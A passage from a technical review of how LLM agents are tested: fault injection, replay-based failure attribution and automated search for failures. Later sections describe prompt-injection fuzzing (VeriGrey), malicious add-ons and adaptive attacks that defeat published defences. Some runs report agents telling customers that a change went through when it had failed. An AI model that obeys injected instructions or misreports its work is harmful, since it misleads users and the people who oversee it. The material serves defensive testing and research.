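When the result of a call is uncertain, much depends on the harness. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the harness's effect separately from the model's by replaying 96 stored model responses through different harnesses. The most complete harness gave each action a fixed identifier, which the target system used to refuse duplicates. This made the actions idempotent, meaning that performing one twice had the same effect as performing it once. The harness also logged each action and, after a crash, checked with the target system whether the action had taken place.

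In 200 comparisons involving crashes or repeated delivery, the complete harness never repeated an action, while each of three simpler harnesses did so 117 times. With its post-crash check switched off, the harness still repeated no actions, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. An airline using this version would avoid charging a seat fee twice but would not know whether to tell the customer that the change had gone through.

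A follow-up test delayed or lost the reply after the target system had acted. Each simpler harness repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the target refused the second attempt because the operation required the record to be in a particular state, and the first attempt had already changed that state.

The protection reduced throughput, with the complete harness handling about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. Xu's trials reuse 24 constructed cases on a single machine, with a target system that Xu controlled, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often live agents repeat actions.

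Retrying is also the wrong remedy for many faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested a harness that chose its response according to the apparent cause of a fault, for example by retrying after a timeout and repairing a malformed argument. This harness completed 98.8% of runs on a 100-task benchmark, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried. When only one recovery attempt was allowed, the rates fell to 94.0% and 85.3%. Both harnesses faced the same schedule of faults, which makes the comparison fair, but the first was designed for a predefined set of failure types, and faults outside that set would probably reduce its advantage.

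### Faults in messages between agents

Agents can also lose or damage information when they pass work to one another. If the triage agent in the airline program omits the confirmation number from its handover, the seat-booking agent has instructions to ask for it, so the conversation can recover. If the handover changes seat 12C to 12D, the seat-booking agent has less reason to ask about the seat.

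In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected such faults into groups of agents working on 100 tasks, including online shopping, administration and software repair. Their injector changes a message after one agent sends it and before the next reads it. They scheduled 16,200 faults in their main experiment, and 15,882 reached their target. Of the runs those faults reached, 80.2% failed.

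Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% when the message arrived incomplete, and zero when the final message carrying evidence never arrived. In one example, the verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

The arrangement of the agents affected success far more than the model did. A chain and a supervisor with a worker succeeded in about 3% of faulted runs. The third arrangement, which added a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent, succeeded in 53.0%. Much of this advantage comes from the design of the test, because the extra link carried a copy of the evidence that the injector did not touch. In the other two arrangements, the evidence had no other source, so no model could have recovered it when it never arrived. The result shows the value of a second route, not that agents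 in this arrangement reason better about faults.

Results from administrative tasks support this explanation. One model's agents lost an observation midway through each of 110 runs. In 82 of these runs, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The definition of success also affects these rates. For some tasks, a run counts as successful only if the expected evidence reaches the deciding agent. The run with the three missing pieces of evidence therefore failed, even though its final answer was correct.

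### What makes a fault-injection test valid evidence?

A run in which no fault fires doesn't show how an agent handles faults. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, this happened in 55 of the 450 runs with the fault mix switched on, and excluding those runs raises the loss from 60% to 67%. In at least 17 of the 55, the agent had made no tool calls.

Excluding runs in which the fault never fired creates a smaller problem, because the agent's own choices then determine which runs are kept. Kraishan's missing-tool fault fired in 71% of trials, and only in trials where the agent called that tool. The tasks in the other 29% may have been easier or harder than the rest. A tester who logs every fired fault can report results both with and without the excluded runs.

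A fault can also make the task impossible. In the MCP-Injector experiment, scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can often do without a tool. The average drop of 60% therefore probably reflects both poor handling of faults and tasks that no agent could have finished. When a task is impossible, a sound test counts an honest report of failure as correct.

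He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, examine a less obvious problem with silent faults. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a flight change succeeded when the tool saved nothing. A tester can claim that the agent relied on the false result despite evidence against it only if three conditions hold:

- Some observation refutes the false result. It has to come from a source at least as authoritative, concern the same booking and request, be unaffected by the injected fault, and be sufficient given what the agent knows.
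- The agent can obtain this observation before it first uses the false result. He and colleagues prove this for each case by producing a permitted sequence of calls that does so.
- In the run itself, the agent actually saw the observation before it used the result.

They applied these conditions to 120 cases from the retail and airline parts of tau-bench, with five agent configurations that included GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5. For each configuration, they injected faults only in cases it had already completed without them.

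In He and colleagues' false-success test, agents relied on the false result in 101 of 141 runs. Their published counts and rates imply the following split.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false result |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Only 17 runs therefore support the claim that an agent disregarded contrary evidence. In the other 84, the agent acted without checking. A harness that always reads the reservation back could address those 84, but the 17 need a different remedy because the agent had the evidence and still got it wrong.

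Models varied widely in how often they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna read it first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false result in one, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it and relied on the false result in all 30. After He and colleagues removed an interface prompt to read the reservation, timely checks fell from 54 of 115 runs to zero, and reliance on the false result rose from 76 runs to all 115.

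Another fault moved a return flight to a date before the outbound one. Agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs, even though the contradiction was visible in the same record.

A test of false success on the airline agent could meet these requirements as follows.

1. Add a tool that reads a booking, and confirm that a scripted run under the fault can use it to find the unchanged seat before replying.
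2. Run the task repeatedly with the injector in place but inactive, to measure normal variation.
3. Inject the fault on the first seat update in every run, and log whether it fired.
4. Record separately whether the agent checked the booking before replying, what it told the customer, and which seat the booking held at the end.

The separate records matter because an agent may correct itself too late. In 27 runs, agents saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false result. By the end of 26 of those runs, the agent no longer accepted the false result, but it might already have told the customer that the change was complete.

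### Why do results on fault robustness disagree?

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored near the maximum on fault robustness, while several later studies report serious weaknesses. One possible reason is low exposure, since Rabanser and colleagues used a retry wrapper that let only about 2% of tool calls return a fault to the agent. This is probably not the main reason for brief, explicit errors. *ReliabilityBench* injected faults into about 17.5% of calls, enough to affect more than half of runs with four calls, and agents still passed 94–99% of runs. However, those tasks were easy, with a pass rate of about 97% on the original requests.

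How long the faults lasted probably explains much of the difference in task success. Rabanser and colleagues' wrapper cleared most faults before the agent saw them, whereas nearly all the faults in the MCP-Injector experiment were permanent. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and scoring, and the MCP-Injector experiment produced too few brief faults for a comparison. The task also matters, as the results for game data and unit conversion show, mainly because some tasks offer another way to get the missing information.

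The evidence on silent faults is stronger because Kraishan compared timeouts and wrong values with the same models and tasks. Agents noticed far fewer of the wrong values, but their final states were about equally good. A benchmark that checks only the final database, as Rabanser and colleagues' airline test did, could therefore give a high robustness score to an agent that told customers something false. He and colleagues found that the weakness persists in newer models.

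The most direct test varies whether faults are silent and how long they last, on tasks with more than one route to the goal. According to Kraishan, the ToolMaze benchmark does this and finds that recovery falls most under silent faults, which it attributes to excessive trust in corrupted results. So when another route exists, whether the agent notices the fault appears to matter more than how long it lasts.

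## Replaying a run with one step changed

Fault injection starts from a known cause, but after an ordinary failure, a developer has the whole trajectory and doesn't know which choice to fix. An agent often decides on a wrong action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, carries out that decision in the next step by issuing the refund, and then writes a confirmation.

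### Rerunning from each step

Suppose a customer asks the airline agent for seat 12C. The triage agent sends the request to the question-answering agent, which describes the seating plan to the customer but doesn't change the booking. A tester can look for the decision that caused this failure by replaying the run with one step changed.

1. Restore the program to its state just before a chosen step, with the recorded conversation up to that point.
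2. Change that step, for instance by letting the model choose again.
3. Let the agent continue freely to the end, and repeat many times.
4. Compare the success rate with that of reruns that keep the recorded choice and redo only what follows it.
5. Do the same for the other steps.

The results might look like this.

| Step at which the rerun begins | Successful reruns out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The triage agent chooses a specialist | 43 |
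| The question-answering agent calls the lookup tool | 10 |
| The question-answering agent writes its reply | 0 |

Reruns that start at the lookup call keep the wrong routing, so they also serve as the control for the routing choice. With the wrong routing in place, the success rate falls from 86% to 20%. In the runs that still succeed, the question-answering agent hands the customer back to triage.

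The outcome therefore depends heavily on the routing choice, but the choice may not be brittle. To find out, the tester keeps the same prefix, rewords the customer's message, and counts how often the triage agent picks each specialist. Each sample needs only one model call.

### Five ways to change a step

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adopts five types of intervention from Shah.

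| Intervention | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Resample an action | The triage agent chooses a specialist again |
| Force an action | The tester sends the request to the seat-booking agent |
| Force an observation | The update tool's success message becomes an error |
| Alter the context | The tester removes an earlier discussion of baggage |
| Alter the policy | A different model takes over from this step |

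Both papers rely mainly on resampling, which shows how the outcome varies with choices the agent would actually make. However, resampling misses consistent errors. If the triage agent always misroutes a particular wording, each redraw repeats the mistake and the measured effect is zero, though forcing the right action would reveal the error. Mahale therefore reads each zero alongside the change rate, the share of redraws that gave a different action.

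Mahale rejects the simpler method of deleting a step, because deletion puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. If the tester deleted the seat-booking agent's question about the confirmation number, the customer's next message would be an unexplained "ABC123". Any later failure might come from the odd conversation rather than from the loss of the question. Mahale argues by analogy with research on the insides of neural networks, where the way researchers disable a component can change their conclusions, and doesn't compare deletion with resampling on real agents.

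### Total and direct effects

A step's *total effect* is the change in the outcome when the step changes and the rest of the run responds. Its *direct effect* is the change in the outcome when the step changes but all later actions stay as recorded. The difference is the *mediated effect*, which works through later actions.

In the airline example, suppose 45 of 50 reruns succeed when the tester forces the request to the seat-booking agent, and 10 of 50 succeed when it goes to the question-answering agent. The total effect of the routing choice is 70 percentage points. To measure the direct effect, the tester changes the routing but keeps the recorded lookup call and reply. Neither the call nor the reply changes the booking, so the run still fails and the direct effect is zero. The routing choice affects the outcome only through what the next agent does, and a developer who inspected only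 the steps that write to the booking would overlook it.

The direct effect can also come from an implausible run. In this case, the seat-booking agent has no lookup tool, so it could not have made the recorded call. When the fixed continuation is improbable, Mahale treats the mediated effect as a bound instead of an exact value.

Let *y* be the recorded outcome, *a*_k the action at step *k*, *a′*_k a new draw of that action, and *u*_>k the randomness in later steps. The notation "do" means that the tester sets the value. Mahale defines

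TE_fresh(*k*) = E[*Y* | do(*a*_k = *a′*_k), new *u*_>k] − *y*,

TE_shared(*k*) = E[*Y* | do(*a*_k = *a′*_k), recorded *u*_>k] − *y*,

DE(*k*) = E[*Y* | do(*a*_k = *a′*_k), recorded *a*_>k] − *y*,

and the mediated effect as TE_shared − DE. The two total effects differ in whether later steps draw new random numbers or reuse the recorded ones.

To compare them, Mahale simulated a chain of four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1. A retrieval step and two irrelevant steps each get their result from a coin flip. A final tool call copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool call results. In the recorded run, both results are 1, so the outcome is 1.

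| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, shared randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant step after the retrieval | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

If the rerun uses fresh randomness, the first irrelevant step appears to matter as much as the retrieval, because rerunning from that step also resamples the retrieval. More reruns would not fix this, since the two effects are equal on every run of this chain. Shared randomness fixes it by changing only the chosen step.

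Shared randomness has a weakness too, because it can hide a step's effect. In about one run in ten, the recorded tool call reverses the retrieval. Reusing its random number makes it reverse the new retrieval as well, so either the retrieval or the tool call is always 1 and the outcome is always 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is then exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. The effects cancel exactly only when the two paths have equal weight, but a zero from one trajectory still doesn't prove that a step is irrelevant.

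The direct and mediated effects can also have opposite signs, as when a retrieved document supports approving a request but also leads a later check to flag it. In Mahale's example, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated effect is then 133% of the total, so ranking steps by this share would be misleading.

Shah uses fresh randomness and handles the false effects of early steps differently, by selecting the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by a statistically clear amount. In the airline example, that step is the lookup call, because 10 successes in 50 reruns are clearly more than none. The lookup call was the last chance to avoid the failure, but the routing choice contributed most to it. Mahale applied both approaches to 60 simulated runs of the four-step chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time,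 while the largest shared-randomness effect belonged to the retrieval in 52 runs. Developers can use Shah's rule to decide where to add a final check and the shared-randomness effects to find the original mistake.

### When two steps share responsibility

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the seat-booking agent writes down the wrong seat and then doesn't read it back to the customer. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so testing the steps separately assigns most of the blame to each.

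Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every way of keeping or redrawing the other steps. In the simulated test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong in 30% of redraws. The failure rate is 1 if the tester keeps both mistakes, 0.3 if only one is kept, and 0.09 if both steps are redrawn. Keeping a mistake therefore adds 0.7 to the failure rate if the other is kept too and 0.21 if it isn't, for an average of 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third.

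The number of combinations doubles with each added step, so the program samples them at random. Shah validated the method only on simulated systems with known answers, and Mahale's results also come only from simulations. Neither shows how accurately replay would find the cause of a failure in a working agent.

### The earliest decisive step

Developers often want a single step to repair. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the *decisive failure step* as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success. For a failed trajectory τ, let R(τ, *t*) be the run that keeps everything before step *t*, replaces the action at *t* with the ideal one, and simulates the rest. The decisive step is

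*t** = min{*t* : R(τ, *t*) succeeds}.

The responsible agent is the one that acted at *t**. In one example, three specialist agents estimate earnings from collecting bottles. One fails to find the price on Wikipedia, but the decisive error comes later, when another uses an assumed price.

The definition works for an agent that always behaves the same way, but it can identify the wrong step when behavior varies between runs. If the first action was already ideal, "correcting" it changes nothing, yet the rerun may succeed by luck and make the first step look decisive. A sounder version would rerun the agent many times after the ideal action and after the recorded one, then compare the success rates. The definition also finds no decisive step when a run contains two mistakes and either alone would cause failure.

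*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) carries out the reruns, but luck affects its score too. A language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. If an agent succeeds in 20% of reruns without any correction, five useless corrections would produce at least one success 67% of the time.

AgentLocate, a method from Xia and colleagues, has a language model read the transcript and judge which step fits the definition, without running the corrected trajectories. The same model then reviews its answer under three further prompts, and the comments become training data for the judge. The group tested the method on Who&When, a collection of failed runs labeled with the responsible agent and step. The table gives the percentages of correct answers when Qwen2.5-7B read each transcript in one pass.

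| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhichAgent | 31.0 | 19.0 | 45.8 | 4.2 |
| AgenTracer | 45.2 | 11.9 | 33.3 | 0 |
| ECHO | 31.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| AgentLocate | 69.0 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 16.7 |

The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 50. With three other models, including GPT-4o, AgentLocate found the exact step in 24–31% of short runs. Showing Qwen2.5-7B the long transcripts one step at a time raised its step accuracy to 37.5%.

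These differences rest on few cases. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 42 short and 24 long runs, so the improvement from 16.7% to 37.5% would be only five long runs. All four models are old, and current ones may do better. Even so, a method that misses the exact step in most runs can only suggest where to start replaying.

The labels also limit the test, since Xia and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often disagree. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, that avoids this problem. For each of its 12,326 failures, its creators replayed the start of a run and planted one error, so they knew the cause. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

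### Removing one document at a time

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used replay to find out which documents a search agent depends on. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions with up to four searches each, reading at most ten passages per search. For each passage the agent read, they removed it from the results and reran the search from that point. In Mahale's terms, this forces an observation. The objection to deleting steps largely doesn't apply here, because a search could easily have returned a list without that passage.

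The group scored each removal by how it changed the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They also gave each passage, with the question, to a model that had seen nothing else, and measured whether its answer improved. This second test resembles the usual way of judging search results.

Over 23,322 removals, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (correlation −0.026). About 36% of the passages helped the agent in the replay test but not the separate reader, and the group calls these bridge documents. For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that named Linda Lingle without mentioning her party did not help the reader, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search.

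Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the 36% figure adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of passages helped the reader at all, so nearly every passage with a positive replay score had to be a bridge document. Just one extra search turn after the removal was also enough for a positive score. The median removal had no effect, and on average, removing a passage made the answer very slightly better.

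More seriously, the paper reports no reruns with every passage left in place, so some of the measured effects may be run-to-run variability, even at temperature zero. Random noise in the replay score pulls the correlation towards zero, and the large sample doesn't remove this bias, although the group expects it to protect the overall conclusions.

Another result supports the proposed mechanism more directly. Names that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages.

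### Keeping replays comparable

A replayed run can quickly diverge from the original. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that chooses from a list of possible actions on live websites. They removed its chosen action from the list and let it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it had reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actions matched in 22.2% and 27.3% of pairs at the following two steps.

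Some of this divergence is the effect under study, because the agent had to do something different at the first step. The reported results also include no reruns with nothing removed, so they can't separate the effect of the removal from the ordinary variability of the model and the websites. The divergence prevents step-by-step matching of the runs, which Aghzal and colleagues needed to compare the model's internal activity. A tester who compares only success rates doesn't need the runs to match, but does need enough runs to average out the differences.

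Shared random seeds can slow the divergence. In Mahale's design, each random number depends only on the run, the step and the repeat, so an extra call in one branch doesn't shift all the later numbers. But the same number can still lead to different tokens if the model's probabilities have changed. For two sets of probabilities that differ by 18%, Mahale calculates that sharing the number gives the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending mainly on the size of the vocabulary. Maximal coupling, which uses both sets of probabilities to draw the token, raises agreement to 82%. Even with this method, if the probabilities differed that much at every token, two 20-token messages would be identical only about 2% of the time. Mahale tested these methods on artificial probabilities, not on a language model.

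Branching from a snapshot, a saved copy of the program's state, avoids rebuilding the earlier part of the run, but the copy may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, with a fixed script replacing the language model. The restored run differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when the tool failure rate was 5%, and at 20 points when the rate was 20%. The snapshots left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference.

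To find this fault, the tester has to compare the restored copies with the original run. Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed it, because five copies of each snapshot agreed at all 24 points. The final grades never differed, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A tester interested only in final success might therefore be unaffected, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this with a language model making the choices. The airline program's random flight number is a similar hidden input.

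A hosted model can make exact replay impossible. In a small check, Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four responses matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 responses matched. The practical standard for replay with a hosted model is that unchanged reruns succeed about as often as ordinary runs from the same point.

The tester must also restore the outside world to match the conversation. If the agent has already saved seat 12D by mistake, editing the transcript to read 12C leaves the booking at 12D, a mismatch that no real run would produce. The replay should therefore start before the update. Tools with lasting effects, such as those that issue refunds, need simulated versions. Mahale proposes labeling each tool as safe or unsafe to repeat, and having the harness block and log any attempt to rerun an unsafe one.

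### The cost of rerunning every step

Rerunning an *n*-step trajectory *K* times from each step takes *K* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps in total. With 50 repeats, explaining one failure takes 10,500 steps for a 20-step run and 63,750 for a 50-step run.

A tester can avoid much of this computation by first rerunning from a few widely spaced steps. Rerunning the 20-step trajectory from steps 1, 6, 11 and 16 takes 2,500 steps. Rerunning from the remaining steps in the interval where the success rate falls most takes another 500 to 3,500. The shortcut works best when one decision causes most of the loss. It can miss a harmful choice if a later step in the same interval repairs the damage.

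## Searching for failures: automated search and human red teams

Replaying a run helps a developer explain a failure that has already happened. To find failures before customers do, testers have to search for them. Every search has four parts, which might be as follows for the airline agent.

- The *space of inputs* is everything the tester may change, such as the customer's messages or the text that the lookup tool returns.
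- The *failure criterion* is the oracle for the search, for instance that the agent changes a booking belonging to someone else.
- The *feedback* is what the tester learns from one attempt and uses to choose the next.
- The *budget* is the number of runs the tester can afford.

Feedback matters most when failures are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 makes the agent change the wrong booking. A tester who draws inputs at random has a 37% chance of finding no failure in 1,000 runs (0.999^1000). Until the first failure, pass/fail results don't help the tester choose which inputs to try next. An intermediate signal can help, such as whether the agent hesitated between two actions or called a tool it didn't need.

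### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers have used adaptive stress testing on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars. In this method, an adversarial search program chooses perturbations and earns a reward when the system behaves worse. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models driving a simulated car on a highway. At each step, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, carry on, accelerate or slow down.

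1. The tester freezes the simulation at one moment, so the traffic stays the same throughout the search.
2. The adversary makes one of nine changes. Two of them set a cautious or an aggressive driving style, and four hide one kind of sensor data (position, speed, acceleration or lane). The others remove worked examples from the prompt, add sensor noise, or shuffle the order of the details.
3. The model makes five decisions under the new settings. The tester scores how much they disagree, or how badly they turn out in the simulator.
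4. The adversary's reward is the increase in this score since the previous change.
5. The search continues from there or from an earlier point. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which treats sequences of changes as branches and returns more often to the branches that have earned the most, while still trying others.

There are 15 ways to leave at least one kind of sensor data visible, and two options each for driving style, examples, noise and order. That makes 240 settings (15 × 2⁴), few enough to test almost all of them and check how well a smaller search performs.

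The group did this for three small open models in 20 traffic scenes each. When settings were scored by disagreement, about 45% of them were unstable, meaning that the five decisions included at least three different actions. In searches limited to about 60 settings, 43–47% were unstable, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that partial searches are efficient. But a random sample of 60 settings would also contain about 45% unstable ones. The result therefore shows that a quarter of the settings is enough to estimate how unstable a model is, but not that the adversary finds unstable settings faster than chance.

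Disagreement between a model's decisions is also only a proxy for failure. If the model steers into another car every time, its decisions show no disagreement, while a change of decision may be reasonable when the model has no speed data. Scoring outcomes would catch the consistent failure but requires a simulator that can evaluate every decision. Even with outcome scores, the group found it hard to produce crashes consistently in new traffic scenes.

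### AdaT²: testing both sides of a rule

For a customer-service agent, the equivalent of a crash is often a broken rule. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that each condition in an agent's policy divides customers' requests into two groups that the agent must handle differently. Their main example is a larger airline agent, from the benchmark τ³-bench, whose policy requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class, so a customer with two business-class flights may move both to economy, but not just one. A boundary test sends a request from one side of such a condition and checks the agent's response.

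The tester sees only the conversation, so the method has to discover the conditions by talking to the agent.

1. A language model plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations.
2. It extracts statements from the agent's replies, each giving a condition and the behaviour to expect when the condition holds.
3. It writes a plain test for each of up to 150 statements.
4. It writes further tests by combining a statement with one of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required input or making two related values equal. The instruction can move the request to the other side of the boundary, or to a different boundary.
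5. The harness runs each of these tests at once, and a language model judges the result. The outcome influences which instruction the method tries next.

Unusually for a failure search, the feedback favours instructions whose tests the agent *passes*, because a failed test may itself be faulty, for example if it checks for something the policy never required. The method is therefore designed to produce many valid tests across many boundaries. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it also penalises an instruction that exposes a real fault.

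The feedback also saved little effort. In the airline domain, the method took an average of 52 attempts to write 50 of these combined tests, compared with 55 for a version that started with the same preferences but never learned from results, and 75 for random selection. Fewer of the tests from the version without learning were valid (84%, compared with 92%). In the retail domain, that version did about as well as the full method in both attempts and validity.

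The method produced 1,176 tests across four domains for an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash. A human expert confirmed a fault in 12 test runs, nine of them in retail. Ten of the 12 came from tests that combined a statement with an instruction.

The group also planted faults by rewriting one policy passage in each of eight copies of an agent.

| Test suite | Airline tests | Airline faults found | Retail tests | Retail faults found |
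|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300 | 8 of 8 | 276 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval, an earlier method | 90 | 5 of 8 | 83 | 2 of 8 |
| Tests written directly from the conversations | 126 | 6 of 8 | 83 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² found the most faults, but it also had more than twice as many tests as either alternative, so the comparison doesn't show that its individual tests are better.

The suites also tested most boundaries on only one side. In the airline domain, AdaT² covered 75 boundaries defined in the policy, tool code or other documents, but only 13 of them on both sides. An agent that refused every cabin change would pass a test that covered only the forbidden one. The expected behaviour also comes from the agent's own replies, so a consistent error, such as the small airline program's acceptance of seat 99Z, can be treated as correct.

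### VeriGrey: keeping inputs that produce new tool calls

Fuzzing is a long-established way to test ordinary software by running it on randomly mutated inputs and looking for failures. A black-box fuzzer uses only the outcome of each run, while a grey-box fuzzer also records part of the execution and keeps any input that produces something new there, usually a new branch of the code. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records the sequence of tool calls instead of code branches, because an agent can behave very differently while running the same code.

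They target *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent retrieves, such as an email or a web page. For an airline's agent, the instructions might be in a note that a passenger attaches to a booking. The tester works on the developer's behalf and can run the agent as often as the budget allows.

1. The tester wraps each tool in code that logs its name and arguments.
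2. For each of the attacker's goals, the program creates a standard injected text, runs the agent on an ordinary user task with that text in place, and stores the sequence of tool calls.
3. It picks a stored text and decides how many variants to make, with one each for a new tool, a new transition between tools and a new overall sequence.
4. A language model writes the variants. It sees the previous text and the tool calls that followed, and ties the new text more closely to the user's task.
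5. The program runs the agent on each variant. It saves any that achieve the attacker's goal, and keeps others for further mutation if they produced a new sequence.
6. It stops when every goal has succeeded once, or after 100 runs.

Step 5 allows partial credit. A text that makes the agent open an unrelated file has not succeeded, but it is probably a better starting point for further search than one the agent ignored.

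The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. It has 97 user tasks with an average of 8.7 attacker goals each, so the budget allowed about 11 runs per goal. The score is the share of goals that the attack achieved at least once.

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 | 88% |
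| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 | 29% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 | 21% |

The paper's headline gain of 33% is therefore in percentage points, and it applies only to the model with the largest gain.

Most of it doesn't come from the tool-call feedback either, because the baseline also lacks the new way of writing variants. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with each component switched off, which is close to a factorial experiment.

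| How the language model writes variants | Without tool-call feedback | With tool-call feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewriting | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Rewriting tied to the user's task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

Feedback adds 6.3 points with ordinary rewriting and 11.1 points with the new rewriting, so it accounts for no more than about a third of the 33-point gain. It matters more for goals that need many steps or sensitive actions, where it raised the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. The top-left figure is the least comparable of the four because the group had to write its own baseline and used a somewhat different rewriting prompt for it.

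A weak search can also make a defence look more effective than it is. One common defence repeats the user's request after each tool result, to keep the model on task. On a subset of 31 tasks, this lowered the baseline's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A developer who had tested only with the baseline would have concluded that the defence stops more than half of successful attacks. Another defence, a tool filter, selects the necessary tools before the agent starts work and blocks the rest. It cut VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 85.0% to 81.7%.

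The group also tested two widely used agents. On Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attacker goals and the baseline achieved six, a small difference with only ten goals tested. On OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install add-ons from a public registry, only one of ten malicious add-ons worked in its original form. After VeriGrey rewrote them, between eight and ten worked, depending on the model. The search could run the agent up to 20 times per add-on, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts.

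### Defences that pass fixed tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks. It re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose searches with small budgets.

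The group instead adapted its attacks to each defence. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended system, selected the best and updated its method for proposing more. The attacks differed mainly in how they produced candidates. One used the model's gradients, another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and a third evolved a population of texts. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

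AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that modify the prompt, including the one that repeats the user's request, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this defence and 95% once it had a full description, so keeping the design secret would have given only modest protection.

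Results on fixed attacks are misleading because developers can tune a defence until it blocks every text in a known collection, but an attacker who sees a text fail will write another one. A fixed collection is still useful as a regression test, because a low success rate shows that old attacks haven't started working again.

These results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case and used different benchmarks for different defences. They also assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so the results show that the defences can fail but not how much computing power an attack would need. Filters that detect suspicious text may still be worthwhile, since the group accepts that these filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

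They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This is strong evidence that automated search misses failures that people can find. We can infer less from it about what a single tester would achieve, because it compares one algorithm with the combined results of many people.

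### Two public competitions

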